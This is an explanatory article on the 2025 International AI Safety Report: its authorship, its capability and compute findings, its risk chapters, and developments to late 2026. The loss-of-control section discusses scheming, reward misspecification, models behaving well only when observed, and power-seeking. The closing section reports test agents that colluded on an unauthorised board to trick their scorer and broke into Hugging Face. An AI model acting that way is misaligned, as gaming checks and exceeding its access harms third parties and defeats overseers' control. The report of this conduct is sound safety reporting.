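# The International AI Safety Report of January 2025: contents and findings

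## How the report was commissioned, written and followed up

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 surveys the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and is familiar to most people from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ninety-six experts contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. The report describes what such AI could do at the end of 2024, what harm it was causing or might cause, and methods for limiting that harm. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025, shortly before political leaders and company executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit.

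### From Bletchley Park to publication

The project began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared account of the evidence on risks from the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat, according to the UK government's official publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Officials at first called the project the "State of Science" report, the name used in the UK government's spring 2024 press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*.

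The UK government published the working rules on 1 February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They provided for two editions that year, in the second and fourth quarters. The first, the Interim Report, came out on schedule. Its web page, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, is dated 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit, where the report was formally presented.

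In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that 75 experts had produced the Interim Report in a very short time, and acknowledged that it omitted many important issues or treated them briefly. He had kept AI companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest. For the full edition, he invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence, and promised more on the unequal spread of AI across the world and AI's effect on the environment. The full edition also included a new section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a clearer account of where evidence was missing.

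The report appeared about a month later than planned. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives the evidence cut-off as 5 December 2024. Bengio added a separate note on o3, a model whose test results OpenAI released after that date, but the chapters describe the field as of early December.

### The contributors

Of the 96 people named, Bengio was the chair and 30 wrote the text. Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, was scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer. Most of the other 28 writers came from universities and research institutes. Thirty-two senior advisers gave the writers direction and comments. The other 33 people sat on an Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee each from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Staff at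 the UK AI Safety Institute and Mila formed the secretariat, which ran the administration and collated the panel's comments.

Bengio recruited people who disagree with one another in public. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has argued for years that machines pursuing badly specified goals could escape human control. Another senior adviser, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, with his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the report. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and senior adviser, expected AI to add only modestly to productivity over the next decade. Hinton, Kapoor and Acemoglu all joined after the Interim Report, so the range of opinion widened between the two editions. Even so, the list does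 not include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and dismisses talk of existential danger.

Outside reviewers also read the draft. They came from 19 civil society bodies, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Royal Society, and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI was not among them, though it reviewed the next edition.

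### The working rules

The rules gave Bengio the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The panel had to meet at least twice, and its members saw a near-final draft. If he and the secretariat could not bring the members to agreement, he decided, and any member who still disagreed could have the objection printed. One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, did so in an appendix to the Interim Report. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever society did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The January 2025 edition has no such appendix.

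Companies commented on the draft, and several panel members were serving officials, among them Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office. The UK government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore slightly too strong. However, the experts had full discretion over the text, and neither governments nor companies could veto it. According to a disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work.

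The writers' task was to set out the evidence and show where experts agreed, where they disagreed and why, without making policy recommendations. On contested questions, such as how fast AI will improve, they therefore often present a range of positions without choosing between them.

AI research moves faster than journals do, and much of it never goes through peer review, the checking of a paper by independent specialists before publication. The writers admitted such work if they judged it to be of high quality. Bengio lists six signs of quality:

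- an original contribution that advances the field
- thorough and accurate use of the existing literature
- a good-faith discussion of possible objections
- a clear description of the methods, with a critical discussion of why the researchers chose them
- an open statement of the methods' limitations
- influence in the scientific community

These are matters of judgement, and the last one favours papers that are already widely noticed, which in this field often come from the large AI companies. The Interim Report's bibliography helps readers identify company research by marking with an asterisk every reference that an AI company published and every preprint with company staff as at least half of its authors.

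The UK government based the guiding principles partly on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Like IPCC authors, the experts reviewed existing research and left policy choices to governments. No government had to approve any wording in Bengio's report, whereas IPCC member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line.

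### Scope and definitions

The report distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the mathematical core that developers train on data. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something that people can use. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app built around it is a system. The report counts a model as general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, many different kinds of task. A system is general-purpose if it is based on such a model.

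A model that handles only text can count as general-purpose AI if it performs a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, also counts because it performs many distinct tasks within one domain. This is a much lower bar than "artificial general intelligence", a loosely defined term for a future AI that would match or surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The report focuses on general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of late 2024.

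The report has three main parts, which cover what general-purpose AI can do, the risks that come with it, and technical methods for managing those risks. It does not assess the benefits of general-purpose AI, although it calls them vast and acknowledges that sound policymaking has to weigh them against the risks. It also excludes narrow AI, which developers train for one task or a few similar ones, even though narrow AI can lead to biased hiring decisions or car crashes. It leaves out lethal autonomous weapons because other international forums deal with them, and it does not examine how regulation might change the speed of AI development.

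### The Paris summit

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris a few days before the leaders met. *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, in the Malaysian newspaper *The Sun*, quotes him as saying there that "proof is steadily appearing of additional risks", and he gave biological attacks and cyberattacks as examples. France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, had signed a foreword to the report promising that it would lay the foundation for important discussions at the summit.

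The report played a small part in the Paris AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025. France had recast the event around investment and economic opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the organisers "relegated" discussion of the report "to a back room" and that presentations on security threats took place in hotels around the city. An account of the summit on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes Bengio's report as long and "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the analyst Peter Wildeford wrote that the 298-page report was well done and that France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss it.

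The AI Action Summit's closing declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), does not mention the report, which had been published less than two weeks earlier. Yet 24 of the signatory countries had nominated experts to the report's advisory panel. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and reaffirmed their commitment to a future scientific panel on AI at the United Nations.

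About 60 countries signed the summit declaration, including China, France and India. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, though none of their stated objections concerned the report. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The US government gave no specific reason, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vance also insisted that AI must stay free of ideological bias and that American AI must not become a tool of censorship.

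Bengio wrote on X that, given the science, leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports his criticism alongside a remark that captured the prevailing mood, made on stage by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai: "The biggest risk could be missing out." Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. In *Devoid of any meaning*, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies (2025) that the declaration did not deal adequately with real-world harms. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, blamed the declaration's weakness for the refusals to sign it.

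In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from safety rhetoric that they considered too focused on existential threats, but they too judged the summit a missed opportunity.

### Later editions and the UN panel

The UK government had agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the countries involved found a permanent international home for the series, and Bengio stayed on as chair. In 2025 his team issued two shorter Key Updates, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report alone. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management.

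The second full report followed on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to concentrate on the areas of greatest uncertainty and avoid duplicating the UN's work. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics from the 2025 report that fell outside the new focus. The global divide in AI research and the concentration of the market in a few companies also lost their chapters, while risks to human autonomy gained one. The 2025 report had listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms, so the 2026 edition is not a complete update of it.

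American officials commented on earlier drafts of the second report but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed, and the United States is missing from the 2026 list of panel members. The Biden administration had nominated its member for the 2025 panel. The writers did not need American approval, so the practical effect was small, but the project no longer had the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

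The UN's own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, grew out of a 2024 proposal by an expert group that the Secretary-General had convened. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and the United Nations describes it as one of the main mechanisms for carrying out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among member states on digital cooperation. The panel's first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, was published on 1 July 2026 with a message from Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers opportunities as well as risks, and its seven domains include the environment and human rights, which the 2026 safety report largely did not cover. The report's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Member states discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.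 The panel's next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

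## What the report said AI could do, and how fast it would improve

The report's chapters on capabilities include two lists on which, in the writers' judgement, most experts agreed. According to the first, general-purpose AI at the end of 2024 could:

- assist programmers and complete small to medium-sized software tasks
- create images that people struggle to tell from photographs
- converse fluently in many languages
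- find and summarise information from many sources
- work with text, video and speech at the same time
- solve textbook problems in mathematics and science up to graduate level

The report also listed three things AI could not do: perform useful robotic tasks such as household work, consistently avoid false statements, and carry out long projects alone, such as several days of programming or research.

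The models' abilities were very uneven, which the lists do not show. Bengio notes that the best models scored above 92% on undergraduate-level knowledge tests but commonly invented citations. The accuracy of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, fell by 17.5% when researchers added plainly irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems.

### The three limits

In 2024, general-purpose models could plan a robot's movements but could not control it well enough to do chores, partly because developers had little data from physical robots to train on. Researchers had begun using video to make up for the shortage. In one method, developers train a model first on a large collection of videos with written descriptions, then on a smaller set labelled with robot commands. In another, a model turns videos of people into action plans for a robot. The International AI Safety Report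 predicted that such methods would soon ease the shortage.

Besides making false statements, models often missed contradictions within an argument and were less accurate on questions about unusual situations, according to Bengio. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a true understanding of how the world works. These errors made the models hard to use for tasks that demand high reliability.

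AI has become much better at long projects since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take over each task in a large, mostly software-based set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so the experts' 2024 judgement no longer holds for software tasks of this kind.

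The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's earlier task set contained few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

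A model that succeeds only half the time also cannot be relied on to work independently. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so the 2024 judgement has held up better for research than for programming.

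### Inference scaling

Between the Interim Report and the full report, AI improved most in scientific reasoning and programming. The report illustrates this with GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People without a doctorate in the relevant field do badly on these questions even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than random guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and four months later o1-preview reached 70%, about the level of experts with a doctorate in the subject.

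Part of the last jump came from inference scaling. Unlike earlier models, which began their answer straight away, o1-preview first writes a long "chain of thought", in which it splits the problem into steps, tries an approach and drops it if it fails. Developers can get better answers from a trained model by letting it write for longer, which uses more compute. Another method is to have the model produce many answers and select the best one.

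Inference scaling has diminishing returns. Two studies cited in the report found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute used on each problem. If ten times as much compute adds five points to a score, for example, the next five points require a hundred times the original amount.

The GPQA scores do not isolate this effect, because OpenAI also trained o1 differently. It used reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for success instead of giving it examples to copy. o1 learned from its own chains of thought, based on which ones had led to a right answer. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and models have since improved fastest in those fields.

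### Agents against engineers

The report's most direct evidence on longer tasks came from Wijk and colleagues (2024), who gave AI agents and expert human engineers the same open-ended AI research engineering problems and varied the time allowed. The agents did better with two hours or less, but the humans did better with eight hours or more. The humans evidently gained more from the extra time, which fits the experts' view that agents could not yet sustain a long project.

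The report's main text describes this result imprecisely, saying that agents did better on tasks shorter than eight hours. The caption to its graph makes clear that the researchers varied the time limit instead. This matters because a short limit on a hard problem rewards quick partial progress, which favors software that writes code in seconds.

The report includes the study because engineering takes more time than any other part of AI research. If agents could do that work, AI might speed up its own development. The report says this possibility had received little study.

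### The growth estimates

Most progress up to 2024 came from scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute. The report estimates how fast each input had been growing for the most advanced models.

| Input | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used for training | 4x |
| Size of the training dataset | 2.5x |
| Energy used by chips during training | 3x |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3x (less certain) |
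| Efficiency of hardware | 1.3x |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. With a threefold gain, a model that took 300 days to train last year would take 100 days on the same chips this year. The low figure for hardware shows that better chips account for little of the growth in compute, which came mainly from companies buying more chips.

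The report projects that training compute will reach 100 times that of 2023's largest models by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. These figures follow from the 4x annual growth in the first row. At that rate, compute grows 100-fold in about 3.3 years and 10,000-fold in about 6.6. Counting from the middle of 2023, those periods end in late 2026 and early 2030.

Better algorithms add to the gains from compute. Efficiency improving 3x a year for three years gives a 27x gain, so a training run with 100 times the compute would be equivalent to one with about 2,700 times the compute at 2023's level of efficiency. This is only a rough guide, because many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Some of the measured gain in efficiency therefore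 depends on the growth in compute, and might shrink if that growth stopped.

Sevilla and colleagues (2024), whose work the report relies on here, studied four constraints that could stop the growth before 2030:

- Power: the largest training runs would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. One company had already bought a data centre with a supply of 0.96 gigawatts.
- Chips: manufacturers could probably make enough for a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's.
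- Data: developers could use up the human-written text on the internet by 2030. Images, video and other material might support runs a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's.
- Moving data between chips: a training run spreads its work over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Estimates of the size at which this becomes unworkable start at 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and go up to ten million times.

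The International AI Safety Report concluded that training compute could technically keep growing 4x a year until about 2030, but probably not after that. The projected 10,000x increase is at the low end of the estimated range for the limit set by moving data between chips, so the margin could be thin. The report left open whether the resulting models would earn enough to justify their cost.

### Training compute in 2026

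The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A hundred times that is 2 × 10^27. For a while, the largest training runs kept to the trend of 4x growth a year. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 25 times GPT-4's total after a little over two years, almost exactly on trend.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. That is at most five times GPT-4's compute and a twentieth of the projected figure. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

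The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter in backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's largest released models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that a training run of around 1.5 × 10^27 would begin in January 2027. If those guesses are right, Anthropic would miss the 100x mark in 2026. Another developer may have reached it, since the leading companies keep their training compute secret. A company did not need 100 times the compute to build one of the world's most capable models.

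Kaplan's data also show that capability can rise while the base model stays much the same. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and "pretraining loss" measures its errors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, 137 to 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the test settings varied, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap is harder to dismiss because the model with the lower loss scored worse. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

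Training compute has therefore become a poor guide to what an individual model can do. This matters for laws that use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models to cover. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that such a threshold alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. The January 2025 report had already warned that estimates of algorithmic progress were highly uncertain and that the true rate mattered for any policy based on monitoring compute.

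Compute still matters to a company as a whole. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that produce better algorithms.

### Why the experts disagreed about the pace

The report says AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and that the evidence supported all three possibilities. It does not give numbers for these speeds. Disagreement about the pace was mostly about what further scaling would achieve.

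Those who expected further scaling to achieve a great deal pointed to scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training resources and its performance. These laws had held while compute grew by factors of a million to a billion. Scaling had also overcome weaknesses that once looked serious. For example, GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. They thought larger models, combined with refinements of existing methods, might match people at most cognitive tasks.

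Sceptics replied that scaling laws are observed patterns, which may not hold beyond the range researchers have tested. The laws also predict a model's average error at guessing the next word, and nobody can work out from that when the model will acquire a particular skill. Some sceptics thought that models relied heavily on memorised patterns. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not always say who the ninth Chancellor was. If deep learning cannot produce common sense or an understanding of cause and effect, progress would require new ideas, which might take many years to develop and apply.

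The report acknowledges a weak point in the memorisation argument. Models had reached medal level on new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose solutions could not have been in their training data. A model can memorise some things and reason about others, so evidence of memorisation does not show how far it can reason.

Inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a model answers, complicated the dispute over how fast AI would improve, because it could bring further gains even if larger training runs began to produce less improvement than expected. Using AI in AI research could speed up progress further, while shortages of data or electricity could slow it.

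### The Chair's note, and the path since

Bengio's note at the front of the report discusses o3, which clearly outperformed its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. He wrote that it had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought was out of reach. The test was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Its creator, François Chollet, reported that o3 scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with 172 times as much compute.

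The note also mentions R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were bringing such costs down. Bengio concluded that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase. He cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would perform on open-ended work.

His expectation has proved correct. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared different growth curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three. Models trained to reason improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its general index to April 2024, eight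 months before the report's cut-off, so the faster trend had begun while the experts were still debating whether progress would accelerate.

Progress in programming and mathematics has therefore not been slow, and "rapid" describes the two years since the report well. The case for "extremely rapid" rests mainly on AI's contribution to its own development. METR examined this contribution, with unusual access to the company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion about AI's role because Anthropic redacted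 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed once, when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this explanation, each company has sped up once, to a faster but steady pace. A second jump at either company would be much stronger evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

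## What the report said about the risks

What AI can do largely determines what harm it can cause, so the experts' disagreement about the pace of progress carried over into their assessment of the risks. Bengio covers thirteen risks in three classes:

- Malicious use: people deliberately cause harm with AI. The risks are fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.
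- Malfunctions: AI causes harm that its users did not intend. The risks are unreliability, bias and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: the mass deployment of AI harms society in ways that go beyond any single model. The risks concern jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

The boundaries between the report's risk categories are loose. Loss of control counts as a malfunction, for example, but the report also covers the possibility that someone deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control. It uses "systemic risk" differently from the EU's AI Act, which applies the term to individual models with a high impact on society.

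The International AI Safety Report separated established harms from risks for which evidence was only emerging. The established harms were scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The emerging risks included large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years. "Established" meant only that a harm had occurred. Researchers had no reliable figures on how often people used fake content to hurt others, and they had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations.

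### Cyber offence

At the end of 2024, AI was much better at finding flaws in software than at breaking into networks. On a test from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. Google's Big Sleep system helped find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix.

Breaking into a network was harder for AI because an attacker usually has no access to the source code and must carry out every step, and one wrong character can ruin the attempt. Without guidance, models failed all the security challenges that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had carried out a real intrusion on its own. State-sponsored hackers were using AI for supporting work, such as translating technical papers and correcting scripts. OpenAI rated o1's cyber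 risk as low.

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws too, so better AI does not automatically favour attackers. The experts expected attackers to gain only under one of two conditions:

- AI automates tasks needed for an attack but not the corresponding defences.
- Attackers have access to the best AI and some defenders do not.

A hospital with old computers and a small security budget, for example, might be slower to adopt AI for defence than criminals are to use it for attacks. Old software adds to the problem, because attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, but administrators have to test a fix before installing it.

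AI's hacking ability has since grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

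The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system was responding to the attack. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zorz notes that the simulated company also ran everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

The outside evaluator Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, where they were less successful. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the "Elite" category.

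In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate was eight months. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took about 10 minutes to do a task that AISI thought would take a human expert 12 hours. OpenAI's risk ratings have also risen. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level above "High". A model at that level can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

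The tests measured only attack, so they do not settle whether attackers have gained on defenders. Their results do make the experts' two conditions more important than in 2024, when the models were still too weak to do as much damage.

### Biological weapons

OpenAI had tested whether o1 could help plan the production of known biological threats. Expert evaluators preferred its plans to those of people with a relevant PhD 72% of the time, and its plans included some details that the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts with planning, and raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium". Tests of earlier models had found no significant improvement over plans that people made with the internet alone.

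Making and using a biological weapon takes materials, expertise and skilled physical work as well as a good plan. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and Bengio noted that nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's instructions. o1's instructions also left out crucial safety information, which could have caused serious accidents.

Better evidence was hard to obtain because governments classify much of the relevant research and international treaties limit what researchers may test. Companies also published test scores without enough detail for outsiders to judge how closely the tests reflected the practical difficulties.

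Some AI models trained on biological data can design proteins for new medicines or predict which virus variants will spread, and the same abilities could help someone design a weapon. Developers cannot simply block the dangerous outputs, because these overlap heavily with the useful ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a later randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This supports the caution in the safety report about treating a good written plan as a sign of practical danger.

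With 153 participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. They used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of December 2026. The trial also did not measure AI's help to experts, which had led OpenAI to raise its rating.

### Loss of control

The experts disagreed more about the likelihood of losing control of AI than about most other risks. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences could be severe, at worst including human extinction. The report noted that milder outcomes were also possible, citing computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

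Loss of control could be passive or active. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast or complex to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Most of the chapter, like most research up to then, concerns the active form.

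Active loss of control can happen only if AI systems are capable of undermining human control and use that capability. Relevant skills include deception, hacking, long-term planning and self-replication. How much skill a system needs depends on the tools people give it and the safeguards around it.

The experts agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to pose any meaningful risk of active loss of control. An organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI found only the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight. The writers thought systems were unlikely to become capable enough to pose a loss-of-control risk within the next several years unless progress was extremely rapid.

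#### Why an AI system might resist control

Someone could instruct a system to resist control, but most researchers worried more about misalignment. Bengio describes two ways training can cause it.

Goal misspecification happens when developers reward something other than what they want. In one study, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

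Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin that always appeared in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. A more capable system might learn to behave well only when it is observed, just as a dog may learn to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home. According to the report, there was little evidence on how likely this was in practice.

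The International AI Safety Report found mixed evidence on whether misalignment would become easier or harder to prevent. People find it harder to judge an AI system's work as its tasks become more complex, and more capable systems sometimes get better at exploiting mistakes in human feedback. However, human feedback had already made offensive outputs much rarer, and AI could help people give more accurate feedback.

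Some researchers based their concern on mathematical models of systems that pursue goals. In Stuart Russell's example, a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. An overseer could interfere with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system would usually do better by escaping oversight. In some of these models, most of the ways such a system could generalise from its training would lead it to seek power.

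The word "most" makes this result sound stronger than it is. Some key models treat every possible way of generalising as equally likely, but training makes some far more likely than others. If training strongly favours goals compatible with oversight, it matters little that there are many dangerous alternatives. Many of the models also assume that a system has definite goals, which researchers cannot directly observe in general-purpose AI.

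#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult test of hacking skills. About 1,200 found one another on a message board that an agent had created without authorisation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a lead agent assigned jobs to others, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

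METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI did not pay them but supplied about $400,000 worth of AI use for the analysis, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

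Much of the activity on the message board was about how to trick the software that scored the test. The investigators concluded that the attack grew out of this effort and that its main purpose seemed to be to find out how the scorer worked. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers.

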